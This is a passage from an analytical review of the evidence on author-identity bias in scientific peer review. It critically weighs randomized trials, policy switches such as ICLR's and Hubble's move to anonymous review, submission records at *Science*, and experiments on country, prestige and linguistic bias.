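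Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that under plausible conditions the test behind these results finds bias where there is none more often than its intended limit of 5%. One problem is that two blinded reviewers measure quality only roughly. Their judgments of the same paper had a correlation of 0.38. Suppose that papers from top companies really are better, and that reviewers who see names ignore them. Those reviewers will still notice some of the extra quality that the blinded reviewers missed. The analysis then attributes it to the company, because the company's name is its only other clue to quality.

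At a correlation of 0.38, about 55% of the variation in the average of two blinded scores reflects something that reviewers agree on. In a simplified linear version of the analysis, about 45% of any real quality gap would then look like bias. For measurement error alone to produce the reported effects, the favored groups' papers would have to be better by roughly 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations of the blinded scores. That would be a big gap, so I expect that measurement error inflated the estimates but doesn't fully explain them. However, this is a rough calculation, and the estimates were already imprecise.

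Bidding also complicates the comparison. A reviewer who saw the names may have asked for a paper out of interest in that author's earlier work, while a blinded reviewer could choose only by topic. The two sets of reviews may therefore have come from different kinds of reader, which makes it harder to tell whether names changed anyone's judgment. This distinction matters less to an unknown author, who is at a disadvantage whether names affect the judgments or the choice of reviewers. WSDM switched to double-blind review in 2018.

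### Two conferences that judged short submissions

Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, avoided the bidding problem at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. The 245 reviewers were randomly assigned to see authors' names or not. Each of the 657 submissions went to four randomly chosen reviewers in the relevant subfield, two who saw names and two who did not. Reviewers judged a two-page summary rather than a full paper.

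On a ten-point scale, reviewers who saw names scored students' submissions 0.53 points below those of more senior applicants. Without names, the gap was 0.18. The gap between applicants from top-20 and lower-ranked institutions shrank from 0.79 to 0.54. Neither change was statistically significant after a correction for testing several traits (p = 0.07 and 0.18). Hiding names lowered the favored groups' scores and left the others almost unchanged, which again suggests that seeing names raised scores for the favored groups more than it lowered them for everyone else.

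Uchida also worked out which submissions the conference would have accepted if it had used only reviews with names or only reviews without them. Students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than other applicants with names shown, and 1 point less likely with names hidden. The institutional gap in acceptances would have fallen only from 18 points to 17, because the scores that changed were mostly for submissions well above the cutoff.

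In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) had 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making reviewed both with and without authors' names. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under both systems. Much of that difference may be noise, since two panels working under the same rule would also have picked somewhat different submissions.

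Reviewers who saw names favored submissions with more senior coauthors, but they also favored first authors who were PhD students or research scientists. Compared with blinded reviewers, they rated Asian first authors lower relative to white ones. Male first authors got slightly higher ratings under both systems, especially when names were hidden, but submissions with a larger share of male coauthors did better when names were visible than when they were hidden. It is hard to explain all of these results by saying that visible names help whoever already has more power.

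Both teams also checked whether names helped reviewers pick better work. Pleskac and colleagues found that ratings made with and without names predicted eventual publication about equally well. Neither predicted the quality of the accepted talks, but those talks had all received high ratings, so there was little variation to predict from. Uchida found that, five years later, the submissions blinded reviewers would have selected had about as many citations as those chosen with names, and the data ruled out an average difference of more than five citations. Reviewers who saw names had no clear advantage on either publication or citations, even though both measures should make their choices look better than they were if later editors and readers also favor well-known authors.

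### Functional Ecology

Fox, Meyer and Aimé (2023) randomly assigned papers at the journal *Functional Ecology* to be reviewed with or without the authors' names, and 1,432 of them went out for review. Showing names helped authors from richer countries and from countries with higher English proficiency, but did not favor either gender. Fox and colleagues treated the country measures as proxies for prestige, though reviewers might also have been reacting to nationality or expecting poor English.

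Hilda Bastian, in PLOS's *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review*, accepted that hiding names appeared to reduce bias at this journal but doubted the size of the effect. All three researchers were editors of the journal and published the results there. Bastian could find no protocol fixing the analysis in advance. The trial also ran for three years instead of the planned two, so it matters whether anyone looked at the results along the way.

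Bastian's most specific objection is to what the trial counted as success. After review, editors could invite a revision, reject the paper but allow a new submission, or reject it outright. The main analyses counted the first two decisions as success, although papers invited for revision were much more likely to be published. For one of the measures of prestige, the effect was statistically significant when both decisions counted as success, but not when only invited revisions did. Fox and colleagues also didn't track papers after this decision, so we don't know how much the policy changed what the journal finally published.

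The editors also sent out for review a larger share of papers from richer or English-speaking countries, whether or not reviewers would see the authors' names. This disparity may reflect differences in the papers themselves or a bias that double-blind review does not remove.

Bastian calls this by far the largest randomized trial at a journal, and notes that most trials on a list of ten such trials found no effect. The list omits Blank's trial, perhaps because the journal assigned papers alternately rather than at random. Blank's trial covered 1,498 papers, according to Tomkins and colleagues, and including it would make the record look less one-sided.

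### How often reviewers work out who the authors are

In all these trials, some blinded reviewers knew whose work they were reading. Blank's referees correctly identified 45.6% of the authors whose names the journal had removed. The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024) reports that 60% of reviewers at *Functional Ecology* knew or suspected who the authors were, and that 90% of those reviewers were right. Largent and Snodgrass put the success rate of anonymity at 53 to 79% across a range of disciplines.

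If half of the blinded reviewers know who the authors are and react as they would to a printed name, a trial will detect only about half of the names' effect on judgment, though it will still correctly measure what the journal would gain from hiding names. Justice and colleagues found that anonymity failed more often when the reviewer was familiar with the author, so it may fail most often for the people whose names help them most. Researchers cannot solve this by dropping the reviewers who guessed correctly, because those who remain may differ in expertise and may have received papers by less familiar authors.

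At ITCS 2023, a theoretical computer science conference, reviewers saw the authors' names only after submitting a review, and could then change it. Shah (2023), in *The role of author identities in peer review*, analyzed 451 reviews whose writers had not yet seen anyone else's opinion of the paper. In 254 of them, the reviewer reported having no idea who the authors were. After seeing the names, reviewers changed the score in 32 of the 451 reviews (7.1%), and the changes had almost no correlation with the rank of the authors' institutions.

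Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with the names. Reviewers changed about 5% of their scores when they already knew who the authors were, compared with 7% when they had no idea. There was no comparison group for whom the names stayed hidden. The low rate may also understate how much names influence reviewers who see them from the start, because these reviewers had already committed to an opinion when the names appeared and knew that someone would analyze any changes.

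### Why the trials disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because most of the medical trials measured the quality of reviews or the average recommendation. Both can stay the same even if seeing names leads reviewers to favor one group of authors over another. Even a trial that compares groups can easily miss a real effect. If a journal accepts 15% of papers and a group has 100 papers in each half of the trial, its acceptance rate has to differ by about 10 percentage points between the halves to be distinguishable from chance, which is more than most of the effects Blank reported.

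The trials also compared different people. The WSDM trial counted 57 established researchers as famous, whereas Huber and colleagues compared a Nobel laureate with a novice, so their larger gap is not surprising. The *Functional Ecology* trial compared authors by country. Visible names hurt students at Cosyne but helped them in the trial by Pleskac and colleagues. Cosyne reviewers may have doubted that students would give good talks, while reviewers in the other trial may have wanted to give them a chance. If so, the effect of a name depends partly on what reviewers think the conference is for, and a result from one field may even be reversed in another.

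## Before-and-after evidence from venues that changed who could see names

Conferences and observatories that start hiding applicants' names can have records of tens of thousands of real decisions. But their acceptance rates may change for reasons other than the new rule, such as different people submitting or the venue becoming more selective.

### Comparing the gap before and after

A method called difference-in-differences removes some of these influences. Suppose a conference starts hiding authors' names, and its acceptance rate falls from 40% to 30% for papers from famous laboratories and from 20% to 16% for the rest. The rate for the rest fell by 4 percentage points, perhaps because the conference had less space that year. Subtracting those 4 points from the famous laboratories' 10-point fall gives 6 points, the estimate of how much visible names had added to the gap between the groups.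 This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the new rule.

That assumption can fail for mundane reasons, such as a change in how many papers the conference accepts. If the conference had kept names visible but accepted half as many papers, the acceptance rates might have dropped to 20% for famous laboratories and 10% for the others. The gap would have shrunk by 10 points, even though famous laboratories still had twice the acceptance rate of the others. The ratio of the two rates is therefore worth checking too.

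The American Heart Association's annual research meeting received about 13,500 abstracts a year from 2000 to 2004. Reviewers saw authors' names and institutions in the first two years but not in the last three. Ross, Gross and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance*, compared the acceptance rates:

| Groups compared | Names visible | Names hidden | Gap in points | Ratio |
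|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vs. other countries | 40.8% vs. 22.6% | 33.4% vs. 23.7% | 18.2 → 9.7 | 1.81 → 1.41 |
| Outside the US: English-speaking vs. other countries | 31.1% vs. 20.9% | 28.8% vs. 22.8% | 10.2 → 6.0 | 1.49 → 1.26 |
| US academic institutions: highly prestigious vs. nonprestigious | 51.3% vs. 32.6% | 38.8% vs. 29.0% | 18.7 → 9.8 | 1.57 → 1.34 |

All three gaps narrowed on both measures, and two roughly halved. Any improvement in foreign research over these years would not explain why prestigious American institutions lost ground to other American ones. The remaining gaps may reflect better work, or reviewers who recognized the authors even without names. This is some of the strongest before-and-after evidence of prestige bias, though it lacks a comparison with a similar meeting that kept names visible.

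### ICLR's switch in 2018

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, adopted double-blind review in 2018. Its reviews are public, including those of rejected papers, and two teams used them to study the change.

Manzoor and Shah (2020), in *Uncovering Latent Biases in Text*, compared papers that had at least one author at an American or Canadian institution with all other papers. On a ten-point scale, the first group's average rating was 0.665 points higher in 2017 and 0.297 points higher in 2018, so the gap shrank by about 0.37 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69). As a check, they repeated the calculation for 2018 to 2019 and 2019 to 2020, when the rule on who could see names stayed the same, and found no significant change. The gap narrowed because the North American papers' ratings fell, so it is hard to attribute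 the change to better research from other countries.

However, Manzoor and Shah took affiliations from the papers themselves in 2017 and from authors' registered email addresses from 2018 on. If email addresses identify institutions less accurately, the two groups would look more alike from 2018 on even if reviewers behaved no differently. The checks on later years could not reveal this, because all those years used email addresses. North American papers made up the same share of submissions in 2017 and 2018, which is somewhat reassuring.

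Manzoor and Shah also looked for bias in the wording of the reviews. They trained a program to guess from a review whether the paper had a North American author. Because the program might succeed by recognizing research topics, they divided its performance by that of a second program, which guessed from the papers' abstracts. This ratio fell significantly when the conference hid names and did not change significantly afterward. Reviews apparently contained more clues about where authors worked when reviewers could see it. That need not mean the reviews were unfair, since reviewers who know the authors may mention their earlier work. For papers with at least one author whom reviewers would probably not assume was a man, neither ratings nor wording showed a significant effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

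Sun, Barry Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, measured prestige by how often other researchers had cited a paper's authors. In 2017, before double-blind review, the predicted rating was about 0.9 points lower for papers by the least-cited authors than for papers by the most-cited. The estimated reduction in this difference under double-blind review was only 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a reduction of more than half.

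Sun and colleagues then divided the papers into thirds by prestige. Ratings in the top third fell significantly between 2017 and 2018, while ratings in the other two did not change significantly. They concluded that double-blind review had reduced an advantage for prestigious authors. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the comparison does not test whether ratings fell more in the top third than in the others. Their regression suggests that ratings fell a little at every level of prestige. Acceptance rates did not change significantly in any third. Sun and colleagues suggest that many of the top third's papers were good enough to be accepted without the advantage, since about half of all papers counted as accepted under their definition, which included workshop invitations.

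Reviewers also disagreed more about the same paper once they could not see the authors' names. The increase was significant for the top and middle thirds, and disagreement did not change again in 2019. Perhaps some of the reviewers' earlier agreement came from the names rather than the paper.

Papers rejected in 2018 had fewer citations after two years than those rejected in 2017. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign that double-blind review was better at identifying weak work. But the new rule also changed when authors posted their papers online. The share of papers posted after the decision rose from 12% in 2017 to 55% in 2018. Sun and colleagues considered this a reason not to compare the citations of accepted papers, and it also makes the comparison of rejected papers doubtful. They also acknowledged that double-blind review may be harsher on novel work, which tends to take longer to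 gather citations.

In 2020, ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with one that had four possible scores. Before the change, papers ten percentiles lower in prestige had an acceptance rate about 3 percentage points lower. Afterward, the difference was about 1.8 points. Reviewers may find it harder to express a slight preference for a well-known author on a coarse scale. Sun's later summary, *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?*, describes the new scale as about four times as effective as double-blind review. I would not rely on that ratio, because the effect of double-blind review in the comparison was indistinguishable from zero.

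The same records can also lead to different conclusions depending on the average used. After the database conference SIGMOD adopted double-blind review, Madden and DeWitt found that the mean number of papers it accepted from each prolific author had hardly changed. According to Manzoor and Shah, Tung used the median instead and found a significant fall.

### Names hidden by busy clerks

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit a proposal, and the IETF announces each one by email. From 1999, clerical staff sometimes replaced some or all of the authors' names in the announcement with "et al.", mostly when proposals piled up before a meeting. Readers could still find every name on the first page of the proposal.

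Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used this habit to study the effect of a well-known name. They counted authors as high in status if they had ever chaired one of the organization's working groups, a job similar to editing a journal. Their basic estimates for 3,719 proposals from individuals imply these publication rates:

| Authors | No "et al." in the announcement | Name replaced by "et al." | Fall |
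|---|---|---|---|
| Including a chair | 15.5% | 3.9% | 11.6 points |
| No chair | 5.5% | 0.5% | 5.0 points |

Proposals without a chair also did worse when the announcement said "et al.", probably because those proposals arrived during a rush. Subtracting that drop from the drop for chairs' proposals leaves 6.6 points, about two-thirds of the chairs' original 10-point advantage. The version published in 2011, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, puts that share at up to three-quarters.

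The staff had little reason to choose whose name to drop, so this comparison is less open to other explanations than comparisons based on most policy changes. However, they hid a chair's name in only 127 cases, and the estimate depends on about eight of them. By a rough calculation, about 5 of the 127 proposals became publications, compared with about 13 expected if hiding a chair's name reduced the chance of publication no more than hiding anyone else's.

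When the announcement included the chair's name, people discussed the proposal on more email lists. The name may have helped by getting people to read the proposal, as Merton suggested, rather than by making them judge it more generously. Consistent with this, hiding names had no effect on proposals that working groups had more or less commissioned, which people would have read anyway.

### Anonymous proposals for telescope time

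Astronomers compete for time on the Hubble Space Telescope in rounds called cycles. *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate in every cycle from 11 to 21. The gap in any single cycle could have been chance, but Physics Today's *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation* notes that it became statistically significant when analysts pooled just three cycles.

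The Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the selection, first tried partial measures. From Cycle 22 it took the lead applicant's name off the front page, then replaced first names with initials, and then listed the team alphabetically. In 2018, for Cycle 26, it removed all names and told applicants to write without identifying themselves. *STScI Dual-Anonymous Peer Reviews* (Sembach, 2021) reports an average gap of 5 points in men's favor through Cycle 25 and 1 point in the next three cycles.

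Using the average through Cycle 25 as the baseline exaggerates the effect of removing all the names. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) reports success rates of 25.1% for men and 22.2% for women in Cycles 22 to 25, so the gap was already down to about 3 points. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, found that the gap narrowed significantly, from 5 points to 2, but they counted every cycle from 22 on as anonymized. Sembach says that the partial measures had no significant effect. Some of the narrowing might have happened without any new rules. Reid had found that success rates were more similar for men and women who earned their doctorates since 2000, and this group would have been a growing share of applicants.

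In Cycle 26, women had a higher success rate than men for the first time on record, at 8.7% (12 of 138 proposals) against 8.0% (28 of 351). Men would have had the higher rate if one place had gone to a man instead of a woman. Men were ahead again in Cycles 27 to 29.

Observers of the panels provide better evidence that names had mattered. In Cycle 21, male reviewers gave women's proposals slightly worse initial grades than men's. This difference had disappeared by Cycles 24 and 25, but men still did better in the final results, after the panels had met. According to Sembach, about 60% of the discussions in Cycle 25 touched on the applicants' qualifications, past work or citations. Under the new system, observers called levelers can stop a discussion that turns to the applicants. The institute changed both what panels see and how they talk, and either change may have helped.

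The change for newcomers looks larger. People who had never led a successful Hubble proposal accounted for 2 to 13% of accepted proposals in Cycles 19 to 25, then 15%, 28% and 33% in the next three. *ESA Science Programme Missions* describes a similar rise as an increase in early-career scientists' success rate, but the Hubble figures are shares of accepted proposals. If more newcomers applied after the change, their share could rise even if each had the same chance as before. *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) asks programs to publish the numbers of applications and selections by career stage, which would show whether the success rate also rose.

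At ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, the share of successful lead applicants who were winning for the first time stayed at about 30% after names were hidden, according to *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (Carpenter, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022). ALMA shuffled the list of team members in 2019, so that reviewers could not tell who was leading, and removed all names in 2021. Applicants who had submitted in every cycle had ranked best before 2019, but they lost that advantage as soon as ALMA shuffled the names. First-time applicants still ranked lowest.

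Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, extended the analysis to more than 20,000 proposals over 13 cycles. The most experienced applicants' advantage remained much smaller than before, and there was no significant change by gender. East Asian applicants' rankings improved, but only starting one cycle after ALMA hid applicants' names, which suggests another cause. In 2021 ALMA also replaced most expert panels with a system in which applicant teams rank one another's proposals, and Carpenter and Corvillón say they cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The 2019 result is better evidence about the effect of names because the panels were still in place.

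Evidence from observatories that had not changed their review policy adds little support for hiding names. *ESA Science Programme Missions* found that the XMM-Newton X-ray telescope, which had not adopted anonymous review, had gender outcomes comparable to Hubble's after Hubble adopted it. *An update to Allocating Time on Scientific Platforms in Outer Space* (2026) describes an analysis of the James Webb Space Telescope's first three cycles that suggested less bias than in earlier space research. But Webb used anonymous review from the start, so it has no earlier period for comparison.

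### When venues or authors choose

*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared conferences that had different rules, which is less informative than following one that switches. It examined 21,535 papers that 71 computer science conferences published in 2014 and 2015, and counted a paper as newcomers' work if none of its authors had more than two earlier papers at the conference. After adjustment for the conference's age, size and reputation, the odds that a paper came from newcomers were 50% higher under double-blind review. For an average conference, that means a share of about 37% instead of 28%. The difference was larger for newcomers who had published a lot elsewhere, while people new to computer science as a whole did no better under double-blind review. Reviewers who see names may therefore favor members of their own community over outsiders, even accomplished ones.

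Conferences that hide names may also have been more open to outsiders to begin with, or may attract more submissions from them. The study had no data on rejected papers, so it cannot test either explanation. It also treated papers as independent, although papers at the same conference share reviewers and habits, so the result looks more certain than it is. Before adjustment, a conference's proportion of newcomers had almost no correlation with whether it hid names.

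Some journals let authors choose whether to be anonymous, which makes comparisons even harder. Authors have the most reason to choose anonymity when they expect their names to count against them. Suppose a journal receives equal numbers of papers from well-known and unknown authors and accepts 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, whether or not reviewers see the names. If 10% of the well-known authors and 60% of the unknown ones choose anonymity, the journal will accept about 11% of the anonymous papers and 17% of the others, so anonymity will look harmful even though it had no effect.

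Optional anonymity also protects authors poorly. In this example, six out of seven anonymous papers come from unknown authors, so a reviewer who sees no name can guess that the author is probably unknown. Well-known authors can still keep their names on their papers, along with any advantage the names bring. *Recommended Actions for the American Astronomical Society* (2025) recommends that the society's journals require double-blind review for everyone, which would stop reviewers from inferring anything from an author's choice to be anonymous.

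## Submission records by institution, country and language

Most journals have never run a trial or changed who sees the authors' names, so at those journals researchers can only compare how submissions from different authors fare at each stage.

### Who gets into *Science*

*Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 110,303 papers submitted to *Science* and its sister journal *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. Both journals let reviewers see authors' names. At *Science*, professional editors reject about 28% of papers on their own. They send nearly all the others to members of the Board of Reviewing Editors, outside scientists who quickly score each paper from 1 to 10. The professional editors then decide which papers go to full peer review. Only 17.4% of submissions reached full review. The journal accepted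 35.3% of those, or 6.1% of all submissions.

Acceptance rates differed greatly between groups:

| Feature of the paper | Group with the higher rate | Group with the lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prestige of the corresponding author's institution | Top fifth: 11.6% | Bottom two fifths: 3.4% |
| Number of authors | 10 or more: 9.9% | 1 to 5: 3.3% |
| Corresponding author's country | US or Canada: 8.3% | China: 2.5% |
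| Topic | Viruses, infection and immunity: 9.6% | Politics, economics and gender: 1.7% |

(The corresponding author is the one who deals with the journal.) These features overlap. For example, large teams tend to work on different topics from small ones, which explains 9% of the gap between the largest and smallest teams. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how much each feature mattered among papers that were alike in the others. Prestige was still strongly associated with reaching peer review, and the most prestigious institutions had nearly twice the advantage of middle-ranked ones. The top institutions' advantage was only about a third as large in the decision after peer review.

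The *Physical Review* had a similar pattern in the 1950s, when the gap between eminent and ordinary physicists came largely from papers that the editors decided on without a referee. Perhaps outside experts rely less on where an author works because they read the paper closely, whereas an editor has to get through thousands of papers a year. But the advantage could also be smaller after review because of how editors choose which papers to send to reviewers.

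Suppose that famous and obscure universities each submit 200 strong papers and many weaker ones. The editors send all the strong papers out for review, plus 200 weaker ones from the famous universities and 40 from the obscure ones. The journal then accepts 60% of the reviewed strong papers and 20% of the reviewed weaker ones from famous universities, but only 45% and 15% of those from obscure universities. Both groups have a 40% acceptance rate after review, even though each paper from an obscure university was 25% less likely to be accepted than an equally good one from a famous university. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which means that the shrinking advantage does not prove that reviewers are fairer than editors.

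### Editors and their advisers

Editors might favor prestigious institutions themselves, or they might follow a board of advisers that does. Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the association between prestige and being sent to peer review runs through the board's advice. The method combines an estimate of how much higher the board scores papers from prestigious institutions than otherwise similar papers with an estimate of how much a higher score raises a paper's chance of going to review. This gives the part of the prestige advantage that runs through the board. The analysis assigns the rest, which is the advantage among papers with the same score, to the editors. If papers from top institutions were 10 percentage points more likely to go to review overall, but only 6 points more likely among papers with equal scores, the board would account for 40% of the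 advantage.

The estimate was 37.9% for prestige, 42 to 46% for the author's region, and 36 to 40% for team size. A similar analysis of the final decision, using how positive the peer reviews were, attributed at least two-thirds of every association to the editors.

These percentages assume that nothing missing from the data affects both the advice and the decision. The quality of the paper is missing, and it very likely affects both. If papers from prestigious institutions have more merits that editors notice but a score out of 10 doesn't capture, the analysis will count the editors' good judgment as a response to prestige. The share that runs through the board may also reflect real differences in quality. For the final decision, an algorithm rated how positive each review was, and the cruder that rating, the more of the reviewers' influence the analysis will attribute to the editors.

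Aaron Clauset, the study's senior author, told the University of Vermont that none of the findings is causal evidence. He is also a deputy editor at *Science Advances*, as LaBerge, Zhang and colleagues disclose in *Manuscript Characteristics Associated With Editorial Review and Peer Review Outcomes*, an earlier summary of the work. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if *Science* hid the authors' identities on about a third of one year's submissions, the experiment would show whether prestige, country or team size influences the board's scores, even if the true effects were half as large as the associations.

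### Authors in China

China was the only region whose authors had a net disadvantage in reaching peer review at *Science* after controlling for the other features. Unlike the prestige advantage, this gap did not shrink significantly after peer review (p = 0.12). Zhang and colleagues suggest that Chinese incentives to publish in famous journals, which have included cash rewards, may have led authors to submit poorly suited papers, which editors then filtered out. If that filtering had worked, the remaining papers should have done about as well in peer review as papers from elsewhere. The persistent gap is some evidence that poor fit is not the whole explanation, though the editors' filtering was surely imperfect.

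Zhang and colleagues also compared US-based authors with and without Chinese surnames. Those with Chinese surnames did worse at nearly every stage at both journals, and incentives in China are unlikely to be the reason. Times Higher Education's *Chinese authors far less likely to be published in top journals* (2026) describes this as bias. Bias could explain the disparity, but the two groups may also differ in seniority, or in the quality and fit of their papers.

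*Gender and geographical bias in the editorial decision-making process of biomedical journals* cites earlier work in which papers with a first author in Asia, Africa or South America were less likely to be accepted than papers from North America, and reports a similar result of its own.

### Reviewers from the author's own country

Submission records give better evidence of bias when they also show who reviewed each paper. In *US and Non-US Submissions* (1998), Link examined all the original papers that the journal *Gastroenterology* received in 1995 and 1996. American and foreign reviewers gave nearly identical recommendations on foreign papers, so neither group was harsher in general. But American reviewers recommended accepting American papers more often than foreign reviewers did. Foreign reviewers also rated American papers slightly higher than foreign ones, though this could be due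 to chance (p = 0.09). American papers may therefore have been a little better, with American reviewers exaggerating the difference. However, editors chose the reviewers and may have sent different kinds of American paper to each group.

Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Geographical Representation of Author Country among Peer Reviewers and Publishing Success*, analyzed 204,718 submissions to 60 science and engineering journals published by the Institute of Physics. They compared reviewers of the same paper, which largely controls for differences in paper quality, and adjusted for how lenient each reviewer was on other papers. Reviewers from the corresponding author's country were 4.78 percentage points more likely than reviewers from elsewhere to recommend something other than rejection (95% confidence interval 3.78 to 5.78). This preference appeared for authors from rich and poor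 countries alike.

Reviewers' preference for compatriots gives some countries an advantage because an author's chance of getting a compatriot as a reviewer closely follows their country's share of the reviewer pool. Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy estimate that the reviewer was a compatriot 30% of the time for American authors, 27% for Chinese authors and 14% for Indian authors. Authors from high-income countries got compatriots about twice as often as those from low- and lower-middle-income countries, for whom the estimate was 2.7%. The preference therefore benefits rich countries on the whole, but it also benefits China and India more than richer countries with fewer scientists.

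If reviewers' preference for compatriots is equally strong everywhere, an American author's chance of a favorable review is about 1.3 percentage points higher than that of an author in a typical poorer country (4.78 points times the 27.6-point difference in the chance of getting a compatriot as a reviewer). This would make little difference to a single paper, although it could add up over a career. It is unclear how much of the preference is about nationality, because compatriots may know the author or work on problems that matter more in their own country.

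Hiding authors' names did not clearly reduce reviewers' preference for compatriots. The publisher let authors choose whether to be anonymous but introduced the option in a randomized order, so Zumel Dumlao and Teplitskiy could estimate the effect from when the option became available rather than from who used it. The preference changed by 0.67 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Their earlier preprint, *Lack of Peer Reviewer Diversity Advantages Authors from Wealthier Countries* (2024), had reported that anonymity reduced the preference to a level indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers may recognize anonymized work from their own country by its topic, references or style.

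### Switching the country on an abstract

Experiments can test directly whether an author's country affects how their research is judged. Harris and colleagues at Imperial College London had 347 English clinicians rate the same research abstracts twice, a month apart, with the source switched between a low-income and a high-income country. Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, welcomed the design because it holds constant the quality of the research and the person judging it.

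The evidence is weaker than that title suggests. According to *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* (Nielsen, Baker and colleagues, 2021), the high-income source only slightly improved the ratings of relevance and the clinicians' willingness to recommend the abstract to a colleague. Relevance also differs from quality, since a doctor in England might reasonably expect a study from a country with a similar health system to be more useful for English patients. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 899 American public health professors each rated four abstracts. A high-income source made them more likely to refer one of the four to a colleague, but the results for the other three were inconclusive. The country had no detectable effect on how strong the professors thought the evidence was.

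Nielsen and colleagues ran a larger test with 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to political science. Each scientist read one abstract, supposedly from a high-status American university, a lower-status American one, or a lower-status university abroad. They rated its originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total score between 4 and 20. The affiliation made almost no difference. The 99% confidence intervals ruled out an average effect of more than about 0.3 points in either direction. Two of the 36 comparisons within fields were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those favored the lower-status university.

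The scientists also said whether they would read the full paper and whether they would accept the abstract for a selective conference. These results were less precise. If an abstract had a 50% chance of a yes, changing the affiliation could plausibly have moved that chance to anywhere from 40% to 57%.

The abstract experiments are good evidence that an affiliation has little influence on a scientist who has agreed to read an abstract carefully and has nothing at stake. They are weaker evidence about journal editors, who may reject a paper after a quick look. At *Science*, institutional prestige mattered most at that early stage. An affiliation is also a weaker signal than a famous person's name, which had large effects on reviewers in the experiment with a Nobel laureate's paper. The randomized trial at *Functional Ecology*, which covered real decisions on full papers, found that visible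 names helped authors from richer countries. Still, the abstract experiments make it harder to believe that reviewers' reactions to the affiliation explain most of a threefold gap in acceptance.

### Judging the English

Even when an author's name and address are removed, reviewers may guess from the writing where the author is from. They are also supposed to judge the writing to some extent. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, found that 16% of the criteria in the reviewer instructions of 56 journals and conferences concerned clarity. A reviewer who marks down a confusing paper is therefore applying the rules, but thinking less of the science because of a missing "the" or plural "s" goes beyond them.

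Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested for linguistic bias with four abstracts about language and communication. They made a second version of each by having it translated into Chinese and back, then editing it to keep the content the same and understandable. One original refers to "the development of tone in bilingual children", and the second version to "development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars in the field rated each abstract's scientific quality on a five-point scale.

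Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found that abstracts in non-standard English got lower ratings, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Only 37 people rated all four abstracts. Because of a survey error, half of the participants saw only standard English, so just two of the abstracts appeared in both versions. One of these was rated clearly lower in non-standard English, but the other was not. When the researchers compared only those two abstracts, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.21). They also did not check whether readers understood both versions equally well. They call the results inconclusive, which seems right.

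In a much larger observational study, Lepp and Smith analyzed 76,453 reviews of 20,827 papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2024, all under double-blind review. They trained a language model to find sentences that praised or criticized the writing, then compared papers by the share of authors at institutions in countries whose applicants usually have to take an English test to study at an American university. Reviewers were harder on the writing in papers with a larger share of these authors, even after Lepp and Smith adjusted for the reviewers' other comments, such as those on novelty or accuracy.

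Lepp and Smith call this bias, but some of these papers may really have been harder to read. The adjustment cannot rule that out, because a paper can be novel, accurate and badly written. An institution's country is also only a rough guide to an author's first language, as Lepp and Smith acknowledge.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave authors an easy way to correct their English. If reviewers had mainly been objecting to grammar, the gap might have narrowed a lot, but it changed only a little. Ordinary factors could also explain this. The data end with the 2024 conference, when many authors were probably not yet using chatbots much. Liang and colleagues, whom Lepp and Smith cite, estimated that a chatbot had substantially altered about 17.5% of the sentences in computer science preprints by January 2024. Chatbots can also help native speakers, and correct grammar does not make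 a badly organized argument clear. The number of authors from countries that require the test was also growing fast, so the papers before and after ChatGPT came from different groups of people.

Lepp and Smith also interviewed 14 people involved in the conference, most of them reviewers and authors from non-English-speaking backgrounds. Reviewers said they associated certain kinds of writing with authors from certain countries, and associated those authors with weaker science. After ChatGPT was released, they began to treat its style as another clue to an author's origin. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025) gives the example of "delve", which some reviewers took as a sign that the author came from a non-English-speaking country. Authors had noticed this, and said they still had to remove anything that might identify them as non-native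 speakers. Fourteen interviews can show that some reviewers make these guesses, but not how often or how much the guesses affect their scores.

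## Gender and race gaps in records, and the experiments that tested them

Comparisons by gender and race can draw on very large sets of records, though the most famous one covered only 114 people. Large sets are available because many funders ask applicants for their gender and race, and researchers can often infer an author's gender from a first name.

### The Swedish fellowships

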